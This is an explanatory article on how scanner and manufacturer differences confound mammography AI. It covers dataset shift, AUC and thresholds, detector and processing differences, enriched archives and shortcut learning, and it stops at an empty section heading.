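# Scanner and manufacturer confounding in mammography AI

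## Screening mammography, AI scores and dataset shift

Screening mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast in women without symptoms, done to find cancers early. Several manufacturers make the machines, including Hologic, GE, Siemens and Philips, and their images differ visibly. Hospitals differ in which machines they own and in how many cancers their image collections contain. An AI model trained on these collections can learn to treat the look of a particular machine's images, as well as the look of a tumour, as a sign of cancer. Researchers call this confounding by scanner or manufacturer. The model may then do well on images from the hospitals it learned from but badly on images from elsewhere.

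### The exam and the score

A standard exam takes two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at a slant from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). In England, the National Health Service invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to 71, and nearly all who attend have no cancer. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers for 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened. Other programmes find fewer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports 115 cancers in 22,673 exams from Siemens, Philips and GE machines, or about 5 per 1,000.

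In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each exam. In most other countries, two readers do, and a panel settles their disagreements (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Readers decide whether to call the woman back for further tests, and the recall rate is the share of screened women who are called back. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women at 22 English centres, reports a recall rate of 7.52% at a first screen and 3.01% at later ones. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy. In the programme with Siemens, Philips and GE machines, the recall rate was 3.1%, with about six recalls for every cancer found. Screening also misses some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due.

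A detection model takes the images and returns an AI score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Transpara, a commercial product from ScreenPoint Medical, is typical. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, version 1.7 marks suspicious spots in each view and gives a raw score from 0 to 98. It then converts the exam's highest raw score into a grade from 1 to 10, which the developer has calibrated so that roughly a tenth of exams fall into each grade. That proportion holds for exams like those used in the calibration, but it may not hold on a machine whose images look different.

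In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) averaged the image scores for each breast and used the higher average as the exam's score, reasoning that cancer is usually in only one breast. They counted an exam as cancer if a biopsy found malignancy within 12 months, so a model is penalized if it gave a low score to an exam followed by an interval cancer within that year.

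### Ten exams, one threshold

Suppose a model scores ten exams on a scale from 0 to 100. Four exams are from women with cancer, and they score 92, 74, 58 and 36. The other six are from women without cancer, and they score 66, 44, 38, 30, 26 and 22. Prevalence, the share of exams labeled "cancer", is 4 in 10.

To turn scores into decisions somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the model flags an exam. Take 50. The model flags three of the four cancers, so its sensitivity, the share of cancer exams it flags, is 75%. It leaves five of the six healthy women alone, so its specificity, the share of non-cancer exams it does not flag, is 83%. It flags four exams out of ten, and if every flag led to a recall the recall rate would be 40%. (In practice a radiologist normally has a say between the flag and the recall.)

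A model's accuracy is usually summarized by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which doesn't require a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer exam scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer exam, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four cancer exams and six non-cancer exams make 24 pairs. The cancer exams with scores of 92 and 74 each score higher than all six non-cancer exams, the one at 58 scores higher than five, and the one at 36 scores higher than three. The cancer exam therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUC of 0.83.

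Suppose the hospital buys a new machine, where all ten exams would score exactly 20 points lower, or all ten would score 8 points higher. The threshold stays at 50.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 20 of 24 |
| Every score 20 lower | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 20 of 24 |
| Every score 8 higher | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 20 of 24 |

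With the lower scores, the model misses a second cancer. With the higher scores, it flags a second healthy woman and finds no additional cancers. AUC is the same in each case because it depends only on which of two scores is larger, and subtracting 20 from both does not change that. Halving every score, or making any other change that keeps the exams in the same order, would also leave AUC unchanged. Sensitivity can change because it depends on comparing each score with a fixed threshold, which did not shift with the scores.

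The algebra is short. If the scores of non-cancer exams follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and those of cancer exams one with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, then, as Tsue and colleagues prove,

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Add a constant m to every score and both means rise by m, which drops out of the difference. Sensitivity at a threshold t is Φ((μ₁ − t)/σ₁). There m stays in.

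This assumes that the scores of all exams shift together. If a hospital runs two machines and only one of them produces lower scores, cancers from that machine can score lower than healthy exams from the other, and the AUC for the whole hospital changes. That AUC can rise as well as fall. Tsue and colleagues describe an "AUC paradox", in which a pooled AUC is higher than the AUC of every dataset in the pool.

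Prevalence affects what share of a model's flags are cancers, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the ten exams, three of the four flagged are cancers. With the same sensitivity and specificity, among 1,000 women screened at the English rate of 9 cancers per 1,000, the model would flag about 7 women with cancer and 165 without. Because cancers are so rare in screening, a test set has to be very large to estimate sensitivity precisely, so researchers often use enriched datasets, which have a much higher proportion of cancers. In the two test sets used by Tsue and colleagues, cancers made up 0.9% of the American screening exams (102 of 11,593, from Washington University in St. Louis) and 31.4% of the British exams (590 of 1,880, from a research database called OPTIMAM).

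### Kinds of dataset shift

A dataset shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify these shifts by cause. They write Z for a woman's actual anatomy, X for its image and Y for the label, and ask which of the probabilities linking the three has changed.

Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z): the same breast would give a different image. *RadEdit* (2023) lists manufacturer, hardware, software and imaging protocol as sources, and resolution, contrast, positioning and markings on the image among the things they alter. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of cancers, and moving from an enriched dataset to a screening clinic brings a large one. Population shift is a change in P(Z), in who the women are: their ages, their ancestry, the density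 of their breasts. (Castro and colleagues keep this last term for tasks where the label derives from the image, as when a radiologist traces an outline, and a biopsy result does not. *RadEdit* uses it for any difference in the people imaged, and that looser sense is more use in mammography.)

The three are easy to distinguish in theory but tend to occur together in hospitals. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) used images from the British screening programme and found that the women imaged on Siemens machines were older on average (62.0 years, against 59.7 for Hologic and 59.4 for GE) and had thinner and denser breasts. Comparing Siemens images with GE images from that collection therefore also means comparing two different groups of women.

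AI scores do not show which kind of dataset shift has happened. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that a change in how images look can alter the distribution of a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. If a clinic's average score rises, the clinic may be seeing more cancer, or a software update may have changed the machine's images. These causes call for different responses. If the images have changed, adjusting the outputs for a new prevalence can make the model's probabilities much less accurate.

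### Hospital, machine and label

A shift between training and use is one source of trouble. Another can sit inside the training data from the start, and a small diagram of causes makes it visible:

- hospital → machine → image
- hospital → share of cancers → label
- tumour → image

The hospital determines which machine takes the image, and the machine affects how the image looks. The hospital also influences how likely an exam is to be labeled "cancer", perhaps because it treats referred patients or because whoever assembled the dataset asked it mainly for cancer cases. Although the machine has no effect on whether the patient has cancer, anyone who can identify the machine from the image can guess the label better than chance, because the machine is a clue to the hospital and hospitals differ in their share of cancers.

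The hospital here is a confounder, a factor that influences both the look of the image and the label. The look a machine gives its images is a possible shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease. Even if a dataset is badly confounded, the model may still have learned mostly from tumours, so finding out whether it relies on the shortcut requires evidence about the model itself.

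The best-known early case comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were labeled "pneumonia", and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. A model trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

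These figures are not conclusive on their own. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, and Mount Sinai's labelling was more liberal than elsewhere. Being able to identify the hospital from an image also doesn't show that the pneumonia model relied on that information. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by building training sets of equal size that differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. With a pneumonia prevalence of 5% at each, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. That pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

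Zech and colleagues also found manufacturer confounding within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). A network distinguished the two departments' X-rays without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the machines were different.

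### Three failures

A mammography model that handles images from more than one kind of machine can go wrong in three ways, which people often confuse. It can rely on a shortcut, meaning that its score depends on the machine or the hospital because that cue was associated with cancer in the training data. It can lose discrimination, meaning that it ranks cancer exams above non-cancer exams less reliably on images from an unfamiliar machine. Its scores can also shift up or down on a new machine while the ranking of patients stays the same.

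Shortcut learning, poor performance on unfamiliar images and shifts in scores can each occur without the others. Hickman and colleagues trained a model to recognise dense breasts, rather than cancer, on Hologic images only. Its AUC was 0.98 on Hologic images and 0.56 on GE images. The model cannot have used the manufacturer as a shortcut, since the manufacturer never varied during training. It performed poorly because the GE images were unfamiliar. A shortcut does not necessarily lower the AUC on any one machine. Tsue and colleagues note that reliance on the machine can move all of that machine's scores together, so that the ranking within each machine looks sound but each machine needs its own threshold. Scores can also shift without a shortcut. Hickman and colleagues cite work by de Vries in which different software versions on one machine model were enough to change recall rates.

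The remedies differ too. In the ten-exam example, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 undoes the 20-point drop. No threshold would fix a model with an AUC of 0.56. If a model relies on a shortcut, a new threshold can bring the number of flags at a hospital back to normal, but the scores will still depend on the machine as well as the breast.

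## How a mammography machine leaves its mark on an image

A mammography machine sends X-rays through the breast. A detector turns the X-rays that get through into electrical charge, and software turns the charge into an image a radiologist can read. Manufacturers make different choices at each step, so the same breast looks different on different machines.

### The X-ray beam

An X-ray tube fires electrons at a metal target, the anode. The energies of the X-rays that reach the breast depend on the anode's metal, the tube voltage and a thin metal filter in the beam's path. Lower energies give more contrast between fat, gland and tumour, but higher energies get through a thick breast more easily.

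*Performance of dual-energy subtraction in contrast-enhanced mammography for three different manufacturers* (Gennaro, Vatteroni and colleagues, 2024) compared three machines by X-raying the same phantom, a 55 mm block of breast-like plastic, on each. Contrast-enhanced mammography pairs a low-energy image with a high-energy one after an injection of iodine, and the low-energy image is essentially a standard mammogram. On default automatic settings, the GE machine took the low-energy image with a rhodium anode, a silver filter and 34 kilovolts. The Hologic machine used a tungsten anode, a silver filter and 30 kilovolts, and the Siemens machine used a tungsten anode, a rhodium filter and 29 kilovolts. The dose to the glandular tissue was 1.64 milligray on the GE machine, 1.91 on the Siemens and 2.66 on the Hologic. For ordinary mammograms the Hologic machine normally uses a rhodium filter and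 29 kilovolts, so its everyday dose may differ. With any given beam, a lower dose makes the image grainier, because X-rays arrive at random and fewer of them form the image.

The beam also varies from woman to woman on a single machine. *Comparison of Mean Glandular Dose between Full-Field Digital Mammography and Digital Breast* reports that the automatic exposure control on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions chooses the voltage and current to suit the thickness of the compressed breast, and that the machine switches between rhodium, silver and aluminium filters. *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from the screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. All its images come from one machine model, GE's Senographe Essential. Most used a rhodium anode, but 2,312 used molybdenum.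 Images from a single machine model therefore vary in appearance, partly because of the breast being imaged.

### Detectors, pixels and noise

Most digital machines use one of two detector materials, amorphous selenium or caesium iodide. In a selenium detector, such as the one in Hologic's Selenia, X-rays release charge directly in a layer of selenium under voltage, and an array of electrodes behind the layer collects it (*Image Quality of Digital Direct Flat-Panel Mammography Versus an Indirect Small-Field CCD*). In GE's Senographe Essential, a layer of caesium iodide first converts the X-rays to light, and photodiodes then convert the light to charge (*Study of DQE dependence with beam quality on GE Essential mammography*). Light can spread sideways before it reaches the photodiodes, which softens fine detail and makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

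A third kind of detector, in the Philips MicroDose, counts X-ray photons one at a time. Screening sites in the same part of England may use different detectors. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, the Cambridge and Huntingdon site used Philips MicroDose machines, while the Norfolk and Norwich site used the GE Essential. Some of the older collections that researchers still train on are scans of film, so every image contains film grain and scanner artefacts.

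Pixel size also differs between machines. Hologic and Siemens both use selenium detectors, but Hologic's pixel size is 70 micrometres (µm), while Gennaro and colleagues list 85 µm for the Siemens machine they tested, a Mammomat Revelation. Hickman and colleagues give 70 µm for both manufacturers. Their images date from 2012 to 2015 and may come from an older Siemens model, for which 70 µm may be correct. *Phantom-based analysis of variations in automatic exposure control across three mammography systems* confirms the GE Pristina and Hologic figures below, and the Fujifilm entry comes from *Automated quality control analysis for American College of Radiology (ACR) digital mammography*.

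| Machine model | Detector | Pixel size | Anode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Senographe Essential | Caesium iodide | 100 µm | Molybdenum or rhodium |
| GE Senographe Pristina | Caesium iodide | 100 µm | Molybdenum or rhodium |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | Amorphous selenium | 70 µm | Tungsten |
| Hologic Selenia 3Dimensions | Amorphous selenium | 70 µm | Tungsten |
| Siemens Mammomat Revelation | Amorphous selenium | 85 µm | Tungsten |
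| Fujifilm Amulet Innovality | Amorphous selenium | 50 µm | Tungsten |

A speck of calcium half a millimetre across spans 5 pixels on either GE machine, about 6 on the Siemens, 7 on the Hologic machines and 10 on the Fujifilm. Larger pixels are also less noisy. A 100 µm pixel has about twice the area of a 70 µm pixel, so if the same number of X-rays reaches each square millimetre, the larger pixel receives about twice as many and has about 30% less random noise relative to the signal.

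Gennaro and colleagues measured the combined effect of beam, detector and pixel size as a contrast-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in average pixel value between an object and its surroundings, divided by the standard deviation of the surroundings. For the strongest iodine insert in the fatty half of the phantom, the ratio in the raw low-energy images was 4.84 on the GE machine, 2.34 on the Siemens and 2.15 on the Hologic. Pixel size could explain a factor of about 1.4 of GE's lead over Hologic, and the beam and detector would have to explain the rest. These ratios can't be used to rank the machines at finding cancer, because they were measured on iodine rather than tumour, but they show that noise differs substantially between machines before any manufacturer's software processes the image.

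Most AI models require images to be shrunk to a common size, which can make a pixel cover more of the breast in one image than in another. Tsue and colleagues resized every image to 1,664 by 1,280 pixels. Hologic's Selenia produces images of 3,328 by 2,560 pixels with the small compression paddle and 4,096 by 3,328 with the large one, and the radiographer picks the paddle to fit the breast (*Technical challenges in generalizing calibration techniques for breast density measurements*). After resizing, the height of one pixel covers 0.14 mm of breast with the small paddle and 0.17 mm with the large one. A speck of calcium of a given size therefore looks smaller in a woman with larger breasts, and the noise around it is smoother.

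### Raw and processed images

The detector produces a raw image, labeled "For Processing" in the file, which radiologists don't read. On Hologic's Selenia, the greys in this image are reversed, so fat appears bright. The manufacturer's software turns the raw image into a second one, labeled "For Presentation", by adjusting contrast, sharpening edges and evening out the brightness between the thick middle of the breast and its thin margin. Each manufacturer does this differently. In *Domain Generalization for Mammographic Image Analysis with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) show images from GE, Hologic, Siemens and United Imaging side by side, and the differences are obvious. They point out that the hardware and the processing are linked, since a manufacturer may need to tune its software to its own detector.

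Image processing also affects human readers. Hickman and colleagues cite work by Zanca in which the choice of processing significantly changed how well radiologists detected microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer.

A model trained on raw images would at least avoid the differences that processing adds, but hospitals rarely keep raw images. Hickman and colleagues report that the British screening programme does not routinely store them, because of the cost. The Newfoundland dataset takes up about 350 gigabytes for 26,988 images, or 13 megabytes each. England screens a little over two million women a year, with four images in a standard exam, so raw copies of that size would add about 110 terabytes a year, and radiologists would not read them.

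Without raw images, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between manufacturers comes from detectors and how much from processing. Hickman and colleagues could not separate the two, and suggest repeating their experiment on raw images. The breast-density model they trained on Hologic images fell to an AUC of 0.56 on GE images but still reached 0.90 on Siemens images. This may be because Hologic and Siemens both use selenium detectors and GE does not, but similar processing by Hologic and Siemens would explain the result equally well.

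Processing can also change a machine's images while its hardware stays the same. A new software version can alter the contrast or sharpness of every image made after the update. *Automated quality control analysis for American College of Radiology (ACR) digital mammography* describes two Fujifilm machines of the same model in New South Wales that ran different software versions. When both imaged a standard test phantom, pixel values in the processed images differed significantly. Small hardware differences between the machines may have contributed, but the researchers attribute the gap to processing. De Vries's finding that software versions changed an AI product's recall rates in Scotland suggests that such differences matter in practice. A hospital that has kept only processed images can't run last year's exams through this year's software to see what changed.

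### Intensity tables and view markers

Hospitals store mammograms in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixel values and a header, which records the machine and its settings and also carries instructions for turning stored numbers into shades of grey. A viewer first applies the modality table, usually a straight line:

value = slope × stored number + intercept.

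The viewing software then applies the "value of interest" table, which selects the range of pixel values to display and may map them to greys along a curve, so that some tissues get more shades than others. A separate flag specifies whether high values are bright or dark. Software that ignores the header can end up with washed-out images from one machine and negatives from another.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, applied both tables to every DICOM image and flipped the reversed ones. This works only if the header and pixels are intact, and the tables can't restore shades of grey lost in an earlier file conversion. One of their datasets, the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), was collected as TIFF files and later converted to DICOM, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts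 it. Kendall and colleagues note that CMMD stores 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 shades of grey. The Newfoundland files use 16 bits, which allows 65,536.

Some marks have nothing to do with X-rays, such as the view marker, a label burned into the corner of many mammograms that gives the side and the view. In the data that Tsue and colleagues used, markers from Washington University were bright and included text, while the British ones were dimmer and had none. When they trained a network on the markers alone, with the breast erased, it still predicted cancer at Washington University with an AUC of 0.691. Markers are easier to deal with than the rest of the problem because they sit outside the tissue. After this result, Tsue and colleagues removed everything outside the breast. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used a similar method. They kept the largest connected bright region in each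 image, which is normally the breast, set the rest to zero and cropped to what remained.

### What normalisation removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy for differences in brightness is to rescale each image separately so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

Per-image normalisation completely removes differences in offset and range between machines. Suppose machine A records fat as 100, gland as 300 and the brightest spot as 500. Machine B doubles every value and adds 50, giving 250, 650 and 1,050. After normalisation, both machines give 0, 0.5 and 1. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant, because the constant cancels in the subtractions and the multiplier cancels in the division.

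Normalisation does not remove a difference in the contrast curve. Suppose machine C has the same darkest and brightest values as A, but its software brightens the middle greys, so it records 100, 400 and 500. Normalisation converts these to 0, 0.75 and 1. Gland is now three quarters of the way to white instead of halfway, and a network trained on machine A may overestimate the breast's density.

Rescaling also preserves the relative level of noise, because it divides the noise and the contrast between an object and its surroundings by the same number. If the raw phantom images that Gennaro and colleagues collected were normalised in this way, the contrast-to-noise ratio would still be 4.84 for the GE machine and 2.15 for the Hologic machine. Rescaling doesn't remove texture either, meaning the way each pixel's value relates to its neighbours'. The blur of a caesium iodide layer, the halo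 that a sharpening filter leaves around an edge and the grain of old film all look the same afterwards.

Normalisation can even add a difference, because the minimum and maximum may each come from a single pixel. If a metal clip from an earlier biopsy or a view marker is the brightest thing in the image, everything else comes out darker. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues describe normalising the images first and removing the markers afterwards. If they ran the steps in that order, a bright marker could have set the scale for the breast before they removed it.

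### Recognising the source from pixels

Networks can easily pick up these traces. Tsue and colleagues trained one network to distinguish images from two Hologic machine models, the older Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions, and another to distinguish the American dataset from the British one. Both used the same image preparation as their cancer model. The first network reached an AUC of 0.978 and the second 0.954.

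The 0.978 is striking because the two machine models share a manufacturer, a detector material and a pixel size. Tsue and colleagues describe the visible differences as subtle variations in contrast and brightness. A test set from a single manufacturer's machines can therefore still contain distinct kinds of image.

But the two tasks overlap, because the Selenia took 95% of the British exams in the screening test sets and 35% of the American ones. Going by those counts, a network that could recognise only the country would score about 0.65 at identifying the machine model, and one that could recognise only the machine model would score about 0.80 at identifying the country. So the 0.978 for machine model must come mostly from the machine itself, while a good part of the 0.954 for country could come from the mix of machines. The rest could come from other differences between the datasets.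 For example, the British women were about six years older on average, and far more of them had cancer.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues ran a harder test, on images that had all gone through the same cropping, marker removal and normalisation, which removed differences in offset and range. They used Mammo-CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on mammograms, and froze it so it could not adapt to the new task. The frozen network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The team trained only a linear classifier, which does little more than take weighted sums of these features, to identify which of three datasets an image came from: Newfoundland, CMMD or the American collection CBIS-DDSM.

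The classifier was correct for 98.8% to 100% of the images in each dataset. Its macro AUC, the average of the AUCs for the separate classes, was 0.9998. A linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of features, so the network's features must have encoded the source in a simple form, even though nobody had trained the network to identify it. The researchers ran the test to explain why adding cancers from the other two datasets to the training data had made a model worse on Newfoundland exams.

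The test that produced the 0.9998 never compares digital machines from two manufacturers, so the figure doesn't measure how much manufacturers' images differ. Two of the three datasets come from GE machines, the Senographe Essential for Newfoundland and the Senographe DS for CMMD. The third, CBIS-DDSM, consists of scanned film, and telling film from digital images is much easier than telling one digital machine from another.

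It is also unclear which differences let a classifier separate the two GE datasets. They differ in machine model, bits per pixel, conversion through TIFF, and patients. Everyone in CMMD had a benign or malignant breast disease, whereas only 149 of the 5,997 Newfoundland exams were cancers and most of the rest were normal, so a classifier could partly separate the datasets by detecting lesions. The comparison of the two Hologic models is better evidence that the machine itself leaves a mark, even though its AUC is lower.

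## How the machine comes to be linked with cancer

The look of a machine's images helps a model predict the label only if cancer is more common among exams from that machine than among exams from others. These differences in cancer rates usually come from how hospitals assign patients to machines and how researchers collect exams.

### Enriched archives

Because cancer is rare in screening, archives collect cancers more thoroughly than normal exams. *OPTIMAM Mammography Image Database* (Halling-Brown, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes how the British archive did this at screening centres in Guildford, south-west London and Cambridge. The archive took in every screen-detected cancer, but normal exams only from all women screened in 2014 and a random quarter of those screened in 2012, 2013 and 2015. Of the 173,319 women in the archive, 6.7% had a screen-detected or interval cancer.

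Research groups then use a selection of these cases, which can raise the share of cancers much further. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) used 3,500 malignant and 500 benign cases from OPTIMAM. Combining such a selection with ordinary screening exams from another country strongly links the look of British images to cancer.

Sampling exams differently from year to year can also link the machine to cancer within a single archive. Suppose 1% of the women screened at a centre have cancer. If the archive keeps every exam from 2014, prevalence for that year is 1%. If it keeps every cancer from 2015 but only a quarter of the normal exams, prevalence for 2015 is about 4%. If the centre replaced its machine at the end of 2014, the cancer rate in the archive would be about four times as high for the new machine as for the old one.

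### The American and British exams

In a preprint funded by the company Whiterabbit AI, Tsue and colleagues combined ordinary screening data with an enriched archive. Their training set had 120,112 exams from Washington University in St. Louis (2008 to 2017) and 16,693 from the British archive OPTIMAM (2011 to 2015). The OPTIMAM exams made up 12% of the total but included 62% of the cancers (5,655 of 9,122).

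Besides exams followed by a malignant biopsy within 12 months, they labeled an exam "cancer" if the radiologist had graded it 6 on BI-RADS, the American grading scale for mammograms, which means that a biopsy has already proven cancer. A "non-cancer" label generally required two years of follow-up without cancer. They left out exams that met neither condition. In the test sets, prevalence differed by country, by machine model and by type of exam:

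| | Washington University | OPTIMAM |
|---|---|---|
| All screening exams | 0.9% (102 of 11,593) | 31.4% (590 of 1,880) |
| Screening, Hologic Selenia (older) | 0.3% (14 of 4,008) | 29.8% (534 of 1,793) |
| Screening, Selenia Dimensions (newer) | 1.2% (88 of 7,585) | 64.4% (56 of 87) |
| Diagnostic exams | 10.2% (327 of 3,218) | 74.1% (180 of 243) |

In both countries, cancers were more common in exams from the newer machine. The training sets show the same pattern with far more exams, so it isn't a chance result from having only 14 American cancers. OPTIMAM's sampling by calendar year could explain some of the British difference. In the American data, the follow-up rule may have removed non-cancers from the last years of the collection while keeping the cancers, because those exams are the least likely to have two years of follow-up. Most exams from those years probably came from the newer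 machine.

In each country, the newer machine had the higher share of cancers, but pooling the two countries' data reverses this pattern. In the combined training data for screening, 8.9% of exams on the older machine were cancers, compared with 1.9% on the newer one, because the British archive, which has many cancers, came almost entirely from the older machine. A model trained on the pooled data could therefore gain by treating the older machine as a sign of cancer.

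### Clinics, sites and markers

Women have diagnostic exams because of symptoms or a suspicious screening result, so cancer is more common among them than among women being screened. If a hospital uses one machine for diagnostic exams and another for screening, cancer will be more common in images from the diagnostic machine, even when the dataset includes every patient.

*Analysis of Potential Biases on Mammography Datasets for Deep Learning Model Development* (Zufiria, López-Linares et al., 2022) describes an extreme case in Galicia, Spain. Its 1,727 exams came from Fujifilm, Hologic, Philips and Siemens machines. Of these, 1,081 were negative and 646 were positive, which here means that a radiologist saw a sign of cancer and sent the woman for further tests. The negative exams had apparently come from hospitals with a screening programme and the positive ones from diagnostic departments.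 The two groups also differed in patient age, individual machines and display settings.

Their network reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out exams from this collection. The team then obtained new exams from screening units, with the machines balanced between positives and negatives. The network's AUC on these exams was 0.501, no better than chance, and it detected 2 of 31 positives.

Counting exams by manufacturer would have given little warning of this. Philips had 271 negative exams and no positive ones, but the other three manufacturers were fairly even. Ranking the exams by manufacturer alone gives an AUC of only about 0.65. The network probably relied on something finer, such as the individual machine, the hospital's settings or signs of the woman's age.

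When each site has only one kind of machine, the effects of machine and site cannot be separated. For example, Cambridge used Philips machines and Norwich used GE machines, so the two kinds imaged different women in different places. A difference in scores between them could come from the detector, the staff or the patients, and collecting more exams from the same two sites would not show which.

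Staff habits can matter too. In the Washington University training images, cancer was about twice as common in images without a view marker (2.6%) as in images with one (1.2%). Tsue and colleagues think this is how their network could predict cancer from the markers alone. Blanking the background removes view markers but not objects on or in the breast. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz labeled skin markers, implants, pacemakers and spot-compression devices in 22,012 images from the public EMBED dataset (*Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, 2024). They found that these objects can significantly change a model's accuracy and distort its scores. Radiographers use spot compression to examine one area of the breast more closely, so the device's outline suggests that someone already suspected a problem there.

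### Collections with no normal exams

Some public collections, such as CBIS-DDSM, the American collection of scanned films, contain only biopsied cases and so have no normal exams. According to *MammoClean* (2025), most CBIS-DDSM cases have a BI-RADS grade of 4, meaning "suspicious". In VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese collection of digital images, more than 90% of the studies have grades of 1 or 2, meaning normal or benign. A model trained on both could do well just by telling scanned films from digital images.

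Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested a combination like this. All their normal exams came from Newfoundland, while CBIS-DDSM and the Chinese collection CMMD supplied only abnormal ones, so every training image from outside Newfoundland was abnormal. On Newfoundland test exams, AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 when they added CMMD to the training data, to 0.640 with CBIS-DDSM and to 0.620 with both. At an unchanged threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

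The researchers attribute the decline largely to the models learning to detect the source, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When they tested the models on mixed sets, where some of the abnormal exams came from CMMD or CBIS-DDSM and all the normal ones came from Newfoundland, the AUCs were only about 0.65. A model that relied heavily on the source should have done very well on these sets.

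The added cases may instead have crowded out the local ones. Each training batch had 20 abnormal images. Newfoundland had only 149 abnormal exams, whereas CMMD had 1,775 patients, so once CMMD was included, most of the abnormal images in a batch would have come from that Chinese dataset. Many of its lesions were much more obvious than the subtle ones found in screening. The experiment shows that adding cancers from elsewhere can hurt performance, but it's weak evidence that a shortcut was the reason.

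### Age and breast density

Machines can be linked with cancer even in a representative sample, because different machines image different groups of women. Hickman and colleagues studied British women who all had normal screening results. Those imaged on Siemens machines were the oldest group, and dense tissue made up 8.9% of their breast volume on average, compared with 7.7% for Hologic and 7.2% for GE. Cancer is more common in older women and in women with dense breasts, so if the same differences between machines held in a sample that included women with cancer, a Siemens image would be a weak sign of higher risk.

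In the study by Tsue and colleagues, a woman's age also helps indicate which country her exam came from, since about a quarter of the American training exams were of women under 50, compared with fewer than 1% of the British ones.

### What the source is worth to a model

Bayes' rule shows how much a model can gain from knowing where an image came from. Write y = 1 for cancer and y = 0 for no cancer, x for the appearance of the breast, and s for the source. Then

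P(y=1 | x, s) / P(y=0 | x, s) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1 | s) / P(y=0 | s)].

This assumes that, apart from the machine's mark, cancers look alike at every source and so do healthy breasts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of cancer = evidence in the breast + log prior odds of the source.

Tsue and colleagues' British screening exams for training included 4,424 cancers and 10,492 non-cancers, which gives log prior odds of ln(4,424/10,492) = −0.9. The American exams included 850 cancers and 93,513 non-cancers, which gives ln(850/93,513) = −4.7. The difference of 3.8 means that the odds of cancer were about 46 times as high for a British image as for an American one. A finding in the breast would have to be about 46 times as common in cancers as in non-cancers to change the odds as much.

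Suppose a breast has a shadow that is ten times as common in cancers as in non-cancers. Going by the training data, the probability of cancer is 81% if the image is British and 8% if it is American. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, rewards a model for giving those two different answers. (The original model also trained on diagnostic exams. Including them narrows the gap to 2.8 units, a factor of about 17.)

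The calculation shows how much a model could gain by using the link between machine and cancer, but not whether a particular model uses it. Zech and colleagues provide some evidence that models use such links more when the possible gain is larger, from an experiment that varied the split of pneumonia cases between Mount Sinai and NIH. An even split gives a gap of zero, 9% against 1% gives 2.3 units, and 9.9% against 0.1% gives 4.7. The AUCs for the 9% against 1% split were between those for the other two, at 0.860 on the two hospitals together and 0.650 in Indiana. The wider the gap, the better the model did on the two hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The changes were in the same direction but smaller when NIH had the higher share.

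### Why balancing the classes is not enough

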